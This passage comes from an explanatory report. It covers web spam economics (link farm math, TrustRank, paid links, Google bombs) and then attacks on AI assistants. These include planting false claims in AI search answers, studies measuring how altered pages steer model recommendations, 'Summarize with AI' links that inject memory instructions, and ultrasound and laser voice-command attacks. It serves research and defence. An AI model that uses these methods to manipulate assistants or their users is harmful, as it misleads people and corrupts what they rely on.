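*t* = *cL* + *ckb* + (1 − *c*)/*N*

Putting the first equation into the second and solving for *t* gives

*t* = [*cL* + (1 − *c*)(*ck* + 1)/*N*] / (1 − *c*²)

With *c* = 0.85, 1,000 boosting pages and no outside links, the target's score is (0.15 × 851)/(0.2775*N*), or about 460/*N*. That is roughly 3,000 times the score of a page nobody links to. It is also at least 460 times the average score, which is at most 1/*N* because the scores of all pages add up to no more than 1.

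Without links back to the boosting pages, the target would score only 128/*N*. These links multiply that score by 3.6, because 72% of the target's score returns to it after each round trip. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score, although it makes no difference whether the target links back to all the boosting pages or only some.

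The farm also multiplies the score that flows in from outside pages by 0.85/0.2775, or about 3.06. Suppose a spammer places a link on a page that scores 300/*N* and has 30 links in all. The link carries 10/*N*, which adds about 31/*N* to the target's score. The spammer would need 67 more boosting pages to gain as much without that link.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* describes spammers who post links to their pages in blog comments and on unmoderated message boards, or slip them into web directories. Others build a "honey pot", a site that offers something useful, such as a copy of a software manual, but also contains hidden links to the spam pages. People who link to the manual unknowingly raise the spam pages' ranking. Spammers also buy expired domains, because other sites often still link to them.

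### Why spammers connect their farms

Two spammers can both gain by linking their target pages to each other and removing the links back to their boosting pages. If each has 1,000 boosting pages and no outside links, the scores change as follows:

| | Separate farms | Connected farms |
|---|---|---|
| Each target page | 460/*N* | 851/*N* |
| Each boosting page | 0.54/*N* | 0.15/*N* |
| All 2,002 pages together | 2,002/*N* | 2,002/*N* |

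Joining link farms doesn't change their total PageRank. In separate farms, more than half of it goes to boosting pages that nobody needs to find. When the target pages link only to each other, each boosting page keeps just the minimum score, and the targets share the rest.

Larger alliances do not always benefit every member. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered ten farms with 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 boosting pages. If every target links to all the others, the smallest farm's target rises from 460/*N* to about 4,150/*N* and the largest farm's from about 4,600/*N* to 5,200/*N*. If the targets form a ring instead, each linking only to the next, the largest farm's target drops to about 4,320/*N*, so its owner would do better to leave the alliance or charge the others for staying.

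These are calculations, not measurements of search results. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina said, however, that spammers already used all these techniques widely.

### Google bombs

Links can also make a page rank for words that do not appear on it. Search engines treat a link's clickable text, called anchor text, as a description of the linked page.

In late October 2003, George Johnston used his blog to ask people to link the phrase "miserable failure" to President George W. Bush's biography on the White House website. According to Snopes, the biography was Google's top result for the phrase by early December, although the phrase appeared nowhere in it. This kind of prank became known as a Google bomb.

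Google did not intervene at first. Mayer wrote in September 2005 that some users had taken the result for political bias, but that the company was reluctant to change results by hand. In January 2007, Google introduced an algorithm that looked for Google bombs in the structure of links. Moulton and Carattini (2007), in *A quick word about Googlebombs*, report that the searches then usually returned articles about the prank instead. They estimate that there were fewer than a hundred well-known Google bombs, and note that these rarely affected common searches. The pranks worked partly because obscure phrases had no relevant pages to compete with, so a few bloggers' success with "miserable failure" is poor evidence that they could have done the same for "car insurance".

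Google ran the algorithm from time to time, and after one run a White House page came back as a top result for "failure". Cutts explained in *Detecting Googlebombs* that the algorithm had not flagged "failure" that time, and that results could vary with changes in links and in how Google collected pages.

In January 2009, the prank spread to Barack Obama's biography because the White House had redirected the address of Bush's biography to it. Search Engine Land's *Obama Is “Failure” At Google & “Miserable Failure” At Yahoo* explains that the redirect also passed on the old links. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush administration hands off ‘failure’ Google bombs to Obama* (2009) reported that Obama's page ranked first on Google for "failure" and second on Yahoo for "miserable failure", just behind Bush's. Search engines have a good reason to count old links toward a page's new address, since honest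 sites move too. But this can give a page a reputation that nobody meant it to have, as also happens when a spammer takes over an expired domain.

### J.C. Penney's paid links

Links that raise a shop's pages can be worth a lot of money. In February 2011, The New York Times reported that the American department store J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding", including the Christmas season. A search specialist whom the newspaper consulted found about 2,000 pages that linked to the store with anchor text such as "evening dresses". Many were on sites unrelated to its products. J.C. Penney denied authorising the links and dismissed its search consultants.

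Google manually penalised the store after the newspaper presented its findings. Within hours, J.C. Penney fell from first to 71st in results for "Samsonite carry on luggage". The case shows that a site could rank at the top for common, valuable searches while a large campaign of artificial links promoted it, and that Google's automatic systems had not stopped the campaign. The size of the drop does not show how much the links had helped, because a penalty can lower a page by more than the links had raised it.

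### TrustRank and its hand-checked sites

Researchers had already proposed a way to make fake votes worth less. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A person checks a small set of "seed" sites, and an algorithm spreads trust from the good ones along their links. The equation is almost the same as PageRank's:

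*t* = *cT*′*t* + (1 − *c*)*d*

Here *t* is the list of trust scores. The list *d* divides the starting score equally among the good seeds and gives every other site nothing. A spam farm's boosting pages therefore no longer receive a minimum score to pass on. Only the outside links still count in the farm's formula, so the target scores *cL*/(1 − *c*²), where *L* is now the trust that arrives from outside. A farm without outside links scores zero, however many pages it has.

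The researchers tested this on 31 million sites from the August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista. To find seeds that led to much of the web, they calculated PageRank on the reversed links, which favours sites that link out widely. Many of the top sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory. The researchers kept only sites that appeared in major directories and checked 1,250 of them by hand. They accepted 178 as seeds, all run by an identifiable organisation such as a university, government body or company.

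They then sorted the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, with each group holding 5% of the total score, and inspected 50 sites from each. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sample in the second-highest group, which contained 665 sites, and about half in the ninth and tenth groups. When they ranked the sites by TrustRank instead and used groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained almost no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average.

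One of the researchers made all the judgements about what was spam, after learning from experts at a search company. More than a third of the sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them a score of zero and could not separate the good ones from the bad. That did little harm to search results, since PageRank already placed those sites at the bottom. The spammers in the test data had been targeting PageRank, so the test does not show how well TrustRank would work against spammers who had adapted to TrustRank.

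Spammers could adapt by getting links from trusted sites. TrustRank does not distinguish between links that an editor chose, an advertiser paid for or a stranger posted in a comment. It limits the damage by dividing a page's trust among its links and reducing it at each step, but a link farm still multiplies the trust it receives by 3.06, even with a single boosting page. TrustRank makes mass-produced pages nearly worthless to spammers but gives them more reason to buy or hijack links from respectable pages.

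Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also used known good sites to find farms directly. They calculated each site's PageRank normally, then again with the minimum score going only to known good sites. If a site lost most of its score in the second calculation, that score probably came from a farm. They flagged about 25,000 sites in the AltaVista index, and around 95% were targets of very large farms. The method therefore raised few false alarms, but this result doesn't show whether it found most of the farms.

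Other methods looked for link farms with suspiciously regular links, or for groups of pages that raised one another's scores. More skilled spammers avoided regular structures, though this lowered their pages' scores somewhat. Honest bloggers who often linked to each other could look like spammers working together.

### SpamBrain and the loss of link credit

Google added a learned system, SpamBrain, in 2018. In a review of its 2021 work against spam, Google (2022) still called links a "core signal" for ranking, so it had reason to protect them. In December 2022, Google announced that SpamBrain could detect sites that bought links and sites that existed to pass links to others. Google was therefore no longer relying only on a formula that counted links, but also using a learned model to decide which links should count. Its announcements do not describe the model's inputs or structure.

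When Google finds artificial links, it tries to cancel their effect. It tells site owners that removing such links after a link spam update may not improve their ranking, because the site cannot regain the benefit the links gave it. Cancelling that benefit is safer than automatically lowering a site's rank for bad links, which would let a shop harm a competitor by buying links to the competitor's site, much as attackers file false complaints against legitimate senders. Google also imposes penalties by hand, as it did with J.C. Penney, but it must then judge who was responsible.

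Google (2023) reports that SpamBrain detected five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, and that the December update found 50 times as many link-spam sites as the previous one. These increases could come from better detection, more spam or both. Google doesn't report how many spam sites SpamBrain missed or how many honest sites it flagged.

Google also says that more than 99% of visits from its search engine were free of spam in 2022. This average includes visits from searches that spammers have little reason to target, so spam could be much more common in searches for loans or medicines without changing the figure much.

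### Renting a trusted site's reputation

Someone who cannot get enough links to their own site can publish on a site that already has them. A loan company might pay a newspaper to host a page of loan recommendations, hoping it will rank better there. The search industry calls this "parasite SEO". SEO stands for search engine optimisation, the business of improving a site's ranking. The practice exploits the same weakness as a sold link, because the ranking system relies on the host's reputation whether or not the host has checked the page.

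Google introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse" in March 2024 and widened it that November. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns that moving penalised content elsewhere on the same site does not solve the problem and may lead to broader action against the site.

Publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews were an ordinary source of income (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission was concerned that the policy affected a legitimate way for publishers to make money (Eunews, 2025). Both sides have a point, because a page can be useful to readers and still owe its search ranking to the newspaper's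 name.

On 30 August 2026, Google's manual penalties under its site reputation policy stopped demoting sites for people who search from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). The penalties still apply elsewhere, so a page that ranks for someone in Berlin can be missing from the results in Boston, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*.

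Accounts differ on how much protection this leaves. In *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), Google says it is confident that it can still combat manipulation. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026), Google said that searchers in the area will not benefit from its spam prevention for the sites concerned.

### How much manipulation still works

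Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show how often artificial links still work. Google's broad spam update of August 2025 did not target link spam or site reputation abuse, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2025). A news digest by Search Engine Roundtable (2026) lists a report that the August 2026 spam update "hit rankings harder than normal". Large ranking changes show that an update had an effect, but not how many of the demoted pages had used artificial links or how many pages with such links kept their positions.

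The dispute over site reputation is indirect evidence that hosting a page on a well-known site still has commercial value, since Google would otherwise have little reason to restrict the practice. The dispute is weaker evidence about the value of links from networks of unknown sites, which SpamBrain may cancel before they have any effect.

Because enforcement differs inside and outside the European Economic Area, researchers could measure the effect of penalties. They could track penalised pages in both areas and compare their positions with those of similar pages that Google has not penalised. To learn whether bought links still work, they would need a separate test in which they bought links for some new pages but not for others. The results would apply only to ranked lists of pages, not to the answers that search engines now write with AI.

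## Planting claims in AI search answers and assistants' memory

Search engines and AI assistants now answer many questions with a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of links. For some questions, someone can influence that text with a single page that makes the desired claim, without needing a link farm.

### How AI search produces an answer

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI search usually works, a process called retrieval-augmented generation. The system first rewrites the user's question as a search query. A search engine retrieves candidate pages, and another program scores them for relevance and credibility. A language model then writes an answer from the highest-scoring pages and cites some of them.

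A false page has more influence on an AI search answer when hardly anyone has written about the subject. The search engine returns whatever comes closest to the question, so a page written to match the question may be the only relevant evidence the model receives. One false page about the capital of France would make little difference, because thousands of pages agree on the answer and the model also learned it in training.

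An ordinary list of results has the same weakness, but it lets readers see where a claim comes from, such as the website of the company it praises. An AI answer restates the claim, and many readers never open the cited page. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach more than two billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The study found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of 98,020 claims from these summaries. A planted claim could easily pass that check, because the cited page does contain it.

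### The invented hot dog contest

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He put himself first, claiming he had eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a championship in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Google's Gemini app were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not, though Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Claude may just have been slower to pick up the article.

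Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. The host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for the subject while interviewing Germain, and an AI Overview described two of the invented officers.

The hot dog test shows that a person with an ordinary website could get a false claim into the answers of three live products without access to their systems. It leaves open how often this works and whether one article could displace an established answer. Germain had chosen a subject with no competing pages, and Gizmodo found no measurable search interest in it.

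A Business Insider reporter then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but the AI tool still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was false.

When Gizmodo checked later, Google's AI Overview no longer named any champion, and ChatGPT called the story misinformation when pressed. Gizmodo suggests the companies had intervened. News coverage of the hoax might also explain the change, since the search systems could now retrieve articles that debunked the claim.

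Germain also found more serious examples. AI answers repeated a cannabis company's false claim that its gummies had no side effects, and drew on companies' press releases to recommend hair transplant clinics and firms that sell gold for retirement accounts. These cases show that advertising gets into answers about health and money, but not whether the companies wrote it with AI in mind.

### Planting articles for ten AI search services

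Liu and colleagues tested the method on a larger scale. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and the Chinese assistant Doubao, and recorded which websites the answers cited. Each service relied heavily on a few sites, with the top 20 supplying between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. Many of these sites publish posts from ordinary users. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms, and 15 had only low or medium barriers.

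In April the researchers published 27 articles on nine of the favoured platforms. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing technology debate. Each contained made-up phrases or figures so that the researchers could recognise their own text in an answer. Eight of the ten services cited an article about the invented concept within a week.

| Subject | Services that cited an article | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated a marker |
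|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing debate | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only services that cited an article, starting from the day each service first did so. Across all 1,004 answers in the first week, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker.

The opinion probably did worst because the services had plenty of other pages to draw on. Nobody had written about the invented product either, yet its markers hardly ever appeared. A question about what to buy also brings up pages about real products, which the services may have used instead. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the three subjects differed in too many ways to isolate a cause.

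They repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, such as foods and places, and at least one service picked up nine of them. Markers appeared in 28.8% of 2,100 answers.

The choice of platform made a large difference. The researchers wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places and posted one of each pair on a favoured platform and the other on one that the services rarely or never cited. The article on the favoured platform always appeared in answers first. Success on the other platforms took at least 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citation within a week.

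Germain's success with his own website is hard to reconcile with that last result. His site may have had a better standing with search engines, or his question may have had even less competition, but neither test can show why the results differed.

The researchers deleted the articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the one about the invented concept when the test ended four days later.

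Companies already sell this service as generative engine optimisation (GEO). Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the company had published 13 posts on five platforms, and within another hour Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. One purchase can't establish the usual success rate, but the researchers confirmed the result themselves rather than relying on the seller's report.

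### How page text changes a recommendation

Researchers can't control which other pages a service retrieves from the live web, so several groups have saved search results, altered some of the pages, and given them to language models along with a question.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested planted claims using 225 products in 15 categories. For each product, they saved ten pages and replaced the most prominent brand in the top three with an invented one. The 12 models they tested recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. No model recommended it in 275 checks with unaltered pages.

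When the researchers altered only the top-ranked page, the rate was between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. Making the same change to a lower-ranked page instead had almost no effect (1–4%). An attacker therefore needs to reach the top of the retrieved list, but may not need a website with a good reputation, because more than half of the top-ranked pages in the study were on sites where any account holder can post.

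Models recommended invented brands less often when they had information about the real ones. The rate was 81.7% for dining but only 22.8% for phones and computers. Bigger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. In a separate test of two models, turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the rate by 18 percentage points for one and 9 for the other.

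Luo and Chen gave the invented brand a big advantage by letting it take over a genuine review and that review's place in the search results. A real attacker would have to achieve that ranking themselves.

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) promoted real businesses. They asked two Claude models for recommendations, such as the best restaurants in a city. A program then edited a saved web page up to 20 times, checking the chosen business's rank after each attempt. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. With unaltered pages, the same businesses never came first in 160 runs. The successful edits worked 80.5% of the time when reused in new sessions.

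The 124 trials covered only four questions, each put to two models, so they are not independent. In 32 of them, the researchers used techniques that had already worked well. The success rate in the other 92 was 43%.

The program succeeded in 10 of 12 trials when it added plain claims as visible text, such as a ranked list with the chosen business at the top, but in only 2 of 12 when it added instructions for ranking the businesses. Defences against prompt injection look for instructions, so they may miss a false ranking, which contains none.

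In one trial, the program put invented review scores into the link and image descriptions of a tour operator's page. The operator, which had not been on the model's list, rose to second place, and the scores appeared in the model's answer as claims from the company's own marketing. After further edits, the operator reached first place and the scores appeared as fact.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report an even higher success rate in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They added optimised text to the search engine's results and moved the target product to first place in 80.3% of cases, across four models and 15 product categories.

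The main counter-evidence is *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), which tested ways of rewriting a page to make it more appealing to a language model, using more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Most had little or no effect, and a page's position in the retrieved list mattered far more. But the rewrites mainly changed style and presentation, for example by using a more authoritative tone, improving grammar or adding references. The conflicting results are compatible if such changes have little effect while a false ranking or an invented review score has a large one.

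Puerto and colleagues also found that the gains shrank as more sites adopted the same method, since they can't all come first. Caville and colleagues altered only one page at a time, so their success rate might fall if rival businesses altered their pages too.

### Checking claims against other sources

Caville and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a ranking that only one page supports, but did not test this. Luo and Chen tried four defences, and none worked well:

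- Telling the model to be sceptical backfired. The six closed-source models recommended invented brands more often, by an average of 24 percentage points.
- Two filters that looked for consensus reduced the attack's success, but they also removed 52–79% of legitimate recommendations.
- Reordering the pages by credibility helped every model but removed only a sixth of the invented brands.

Agreement among sources is a poor test of whether a new restaurant exists, since a real one may have no more reviews than an invented one. An attacker can also create agreement by publishing on several sites, as the GEO company did for $14. Liu and colleagues propose looking for signs of these campaigns, such as near-identical posts appearing on several platforms at almost the same time. They have not measured how many campaigns this would catch or how many honest posts it would flag.

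### False customer-service numbers

People have already lost money because of false information in AI answers. In 2025 Alex Rivlin, a business owner, searched for the customer-service number of the cruise line Royal Caribbean and called the one in Google's AI Overview. The person who answered asked for his card details and began to add fees. Rivlin hung up, but a few hours later he found unauthorised charges on his account, according to Gizbot.

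Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a similar call to a false number for Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service. The supposed support agent asked the caller to share their screen and accept a payment request. Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat, so, as with the hot dog contest, there was no correct answer to compete with the false one.

Gizbot explains that fraudsters post their phone numbers on small forums, blogs and review sites until search engines treat the numbers as credible. Gizmodo reports that the security company Aurascape found planted numbers in answers from Perplexity as well as Google. Fraudsters had used the same trick on ordinary search results for years. AI answers make it more convincing because they show the caller an official-looking number without the forum it came from.

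No source gives the number of victims. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, mentions financial losses, but it is a machine-written summary and should not count as separate confirmation. The safest way to find a company's phone number is to open its own website or app.

### "Summarize with AI" links that change an assistant's memory

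Many assistants store facts and preferences for use in later conversations. A claim planted in this memory can influence a user's conversations for weeks, though it affects only that user, while a planted web page can affect everyone who asks a particular question.

Microsoft reported in February 2026 that companies were trying to plant claims about themselves in AI assistants' memory through website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Each button links to an assistant, and the link's address contains a prompt, which most major assistants accept in this form. When a visitor clicks, the assistant opens with the prompt in its input box and runs it. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

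If the assistant complies, it stores this as one of the user's own preferences. When the user later asks for advice about that kind of product, probably having forgotten the button, the system can give the model the stored text along with the question, and the model may favour the company.

Planting a claim in an assistant's memory through a link is a kind of prompt injection, but the text arrives as the user's own request, so a defence that separates the user's requests from outside content may miss it. A more direct defence would be for the assistant to ask the user before saving anything that came from a link.

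Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole paragraphs of advertising in assistants' memory. Companies don't need technical skill to do this, because free code and website plugins create the buttons.

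Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider after clicking such a button is hypothetical. The count leaves out buttons whose links never appeared in the email traffic, so many more than 31 companies could be using them.

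Most assistants let users view and delete the memories they have stored. Microsoft advises security teams to search for links that point to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search should find the prompts now in circulation, but a company could evade it by choosing other words, as spammers do with word-based filters.

### Google's policy change of 15 May 2026

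The companies in Microsoft's study probably considered the buttons marketing. People disagree in a similar way about web pages written to influence AI answers.

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the opening of its spam policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" in its definition of spam. The definition had not mentioned AI before, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policies also cover several methods described above, including hidden text, spam posts on sites that accept user content, and false contact details for a business.

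*Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole*, by the search marketing agency SEO Sherpa, presents the change as the end of a profitable industry that sold biased lists and manufactured brand mentions. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, points out that Google added no new rules and only confirmed that the existing ones apply to AI answers. Google's *Latest documentation updates* (2026) supports PPC Land's reading, since it calls the change a clarification.

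Google accepts some attempts to appear in AI answers. Its guide to optimising websites for these answers, published in the same month (Google, 2026), recommends original, useful content and established search optimisation methods.

The difficult cases lie between that advice and outright fraud. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a shop that claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones. A model is likely to recommend it to someone who searches for those words, even if the claim is false. Matching a page to the words people search for is normal practice in search optimisation, so a rule against it would also catch honest shops. To tell honest shops from dishonest ones, Google might have to decide whether the claim is true.

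Lists in which a company ranks its own product first are another example. Germain cites a study that found ChatGPT relying on such lists for about 44% of questions about the best product of some kind. Readers can allow for the bias when they find the list on the company's website, but they may not know where the ranking came from when they read it in an AI answer. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that Google has warned against self-serving lists, and its digest from the following month says Google has also warned against manipulating mentions of a brand for AI.

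The policy applies only to Google Search, so it does not stop ChatGPT or Doubao from citing a page that Google has removed, nor does it cover what a link stores in an assistant's memory. Liu and colleagues experimented on live services before the change, so repeating their experiments on Google's AI search could show whether the new wording has led to stricter enforcement.

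## Voice assistants triggered by broadcasts, ultrasound and light

A voice assistant acts on whatever its microphone picks up, which can be a television advertisement, ultrasound or a laser beam. Early smart speakers did little to check whether a command came from their owner.

### From sound to action

Suppose someone asks a smart speaker to open the garage door. The microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage. The device amplifies this signal, filters out frequencies too high for people to hear, and converts the rest to numbers. A program on the device listens for the wake word, such as "Alexa". According to Amazon, an Echo speaker sends a request to the company's servers only after it detects the wake word or someone presses the action button. A speech recogniser then turns the sound into text, and other software identifies the command and opens the door.

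No step in this sequence requires proof of who is speaking. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found that smart speakers came with recognition of individual voices switched off. When turned on, it mainly served to personalise answers. Google Home and Alexa speakers then refused to make purchases for an unfamiliar voice but would still unlock a door.

Phones were stricter and responded only to a wake word in the owner's voice. However, Google's and Apple's software checked only the wake word, so a woman's phone would obey a command in a man's voice if a woman's voice had spoken the wake word. Sugawara's team tried the 18 English voices of an online text-to-speech service and found a match for each of the four phones and tablets they tested. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, had earlier trained Siri on one synthetic voice and activated it with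 35 of 89 others.

Some commands also required a spoken PIN, though commands to open a garage door often did not. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before the user had to open the phone app, but Google Assistant left the check to the maker of the connected device. A popular smart lock from August accepted PINs as short as one digit and allowed unlimited attempts. Sugawara and colleagues wrote a program that spoke one four-digit PIN after another and eventually unlocked the door. Each attempt took about 13 seconds, so trying all 10,000 PINs would take about 36 hours.

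### The Burger King advertisement

On 12 April 2017 Burger King aired an American television advertisement in which an actor said Google's wake phrase and asked what a Whopper was. In response, nearby Google Home speakers read out the first line of Wikipedia's article on the burger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home* reports that the advertisement also triggered phones.

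About three hours later, the speakers still lit up when the advertisement played but no longer answered, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017). They still answered people who asked about the burger, so Google had probably blocked the recording and not the question, though it did not comment. That night Burger King broadcast versions with altered sound, which the company said worked every time. It had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a block that matches one recording can easily miss another.

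The speech recogniser correctly recognised the actor's question, but the system had no evidence that anyone in the room wanted an answer. Strangers also influenced what the speakers read out by editing the Wikipedia article to call the burger "cancer-causing" and list cyanide as an ingredient.

### How Amazon recognises a broadcast

Amazon tries to keep Alexa silent during broadcasts with acoustic fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from sound. VentureBeat described the method before the 2019 Super Bowl. The software makes a grid that shows, on a logarithmic scale, how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. It goes through the grid in blocks of two by two cells and stores one bit for each block. In the classic method that Amazon adapted, the bit records whether the following number is positive:

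(*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)

Here *a* and *b* are the energies in two neighbouring bands, and *c* and *d* are the energies in the same bands a moment earlier. Turning up the television adds the same amount to all four, so the bit does not change. Two recordings match if only a small share of their bits differ. (VentureBeat's article has this rule the wrong way round.)

Amazon stores fingerprints of advertisements it receives in advance. Most Echo speakers hold a few current fingerprints so that, ideally, those advertisements do not wake them. To detect other broadcasts, Amazon's servers compare each request with a sample of others that arrive at about the same time. If the audio matches requests from at least two other customers, the system treats it as a possible broadcast and examines it more closely.

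Amazon said this could stop 80% to 90% of devices from responding to an unexpected broadcast, Fortune (2018) reported. If such a broadcast reached a million Echo speakers, 100,000 to 200,000 might still respond. Amazon's *Audio Fingerprinting*, a guide for advertisers, warns that the process is unreliable for advertisements that begin with "Alexa". It also advises against using the word in advertisements that play on an Alexa device.

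Fingerprinting offers little protection when someone plays a command into a single house, because no other customers send matching requests. Amazon has also trained a model to distinguish televisions from people, partly by comparing when a sound reaches each of an Echo's microphones. According to VentureBeat, this improved recognition of broadcast sound by 8% to 37%, depending on the type of audio.

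### Waking up by accident

An assistant can also activate when nobody has said the wake word. Researchers found, for example, that "cocaine noodles" could pass for "OK Google". An accidental activation can send part of a private conversation to the company's servers.

*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes a way to find accidental activations automatically. The researchers played television shows, news and other recordings to 11 smart speakers and used light sensors to detect when each speaker's indicator lit up. Two people independently checked that the recording did not contain the wake word. The number of activations depends on what the researchers played and how close the speakers were, so it is not a rate for an ordinary home.

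Amazon introduced a second check for products with Alexa built in. When the device detects the wake word, cloud software checks the sound again and closes the connection if the first detection was wrong. This can correct an accidental activation, but a check like this would not have stopped the Burger King advertisement, which contained the real wake phrase.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

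People cannot hear sound above about 20 kHz, but many microphones can pick it up. The device normally filters it out before speech recognition. DolphinAttack sends a voice command as ultrasound, and the microphone creates a copy of it at audible frequencies before the signal reaches the filter, so the copy passes through.

Let *m* be the sound wave of the spoken command. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, and the loudspeaker emits *s* = (1 + *m*)cos(*ωt*), where *ω* sets the carrier's frequency. An ideal microphone's output would be proportional to *s*. A real microphone's output is closer to *As* + *Bs*², and the squared term recovers the command:

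*Bs*² = (*B*/2)(1 + *m*)² + (*B*/2)(1 + *m*)²cos(2*ωt*)

output after the filter = *B*/2 + *Bm* + *Bm*²/2

The filter removes *As* and the cos(2*ωt*) term, because both are ultrasonic. The constant *B*/2 makes no sound. *Bm* is the original command, and *Bm*²/2 is distortion, which is relatively weak when *m* is small.

The attacker must also transmit the plain carrier, the "1" in (1 + *m*). Without it, only the distortion would remain. Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) describes a similar attack in which adding the carrier is a separate step.

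The carrier's frequency also matters, because adding a voice command to it produces sound at frequencies above and below it. A command with frequencies up to 6 kHz needs a carrier above 26 kHz to keep all of the sound above 20 kHz. When Zhang and colleagues used carriers of 20 and 21 kHz in one test, some of the sound was audible and resembled crickets.

### What DolphinAttack achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 types of device with seven speech recognition systems. They counted a command as successful only if the system recognised every word. Most tests used laboratory equipment in a room with the noise level of an office. The table shows the greatest distances for a selection of devices:

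| Device | Command, after manual activation | Wake word |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | Not applicable |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Failed | 2 cm |

The iPhones all ran Siri, so the large differences between them were probably due mainly to their microphones and circuits. The researchers also used ultrasound to start a FaceTime call, put a phone into airplane mode and operate the Audi's navigation system.

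A portable version, made from a phone and less than $3 worth of added parts, worked only within 27 cm. Noise also reduced the attack's success. An Apple Watch recognised the airplane-mode command every time with office noise, but only 30% of the time with street noise.

An attacker can't extend the range simply by turning up the volume, because a powerful loudspeaker distorts the signal the same way the microphone does and makes the command audible. Sugawara and colleagues describe a later attack that reached 7.6 metres by splitting the signal among 61 loudspeakers.

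### Commands sent by laser

Light can carry a command much further. In LightCommands, which Sugawara's team made public in November 2019, an attacker shines a laser into a device's microphone opening. The laser's brightness follows the sound wave of a spoken command, and the microphone responds as it would to sound.

To find out why microphones respond to light, the researchers opened one and aimed the laser at its parts separately. Less than 0.1 milliwatts on the chip that processes the signal produced the microphone's maximum output. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped this effect, but the microphone still responded when the laser hit its diaphragm, the thin membrane that moves with sound. The light therefore seems to both create a current in the chip and make the diaphragm vibrate.

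The team tested 17 products. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised all four test commands three times in a row. For one assistant they used three commands, because it never recognised the word "laser". They used a 5-milliwatt beam, the American limit for consumer laser pointers, and a 60-milliwatt beam.

| Device | Minimum power at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
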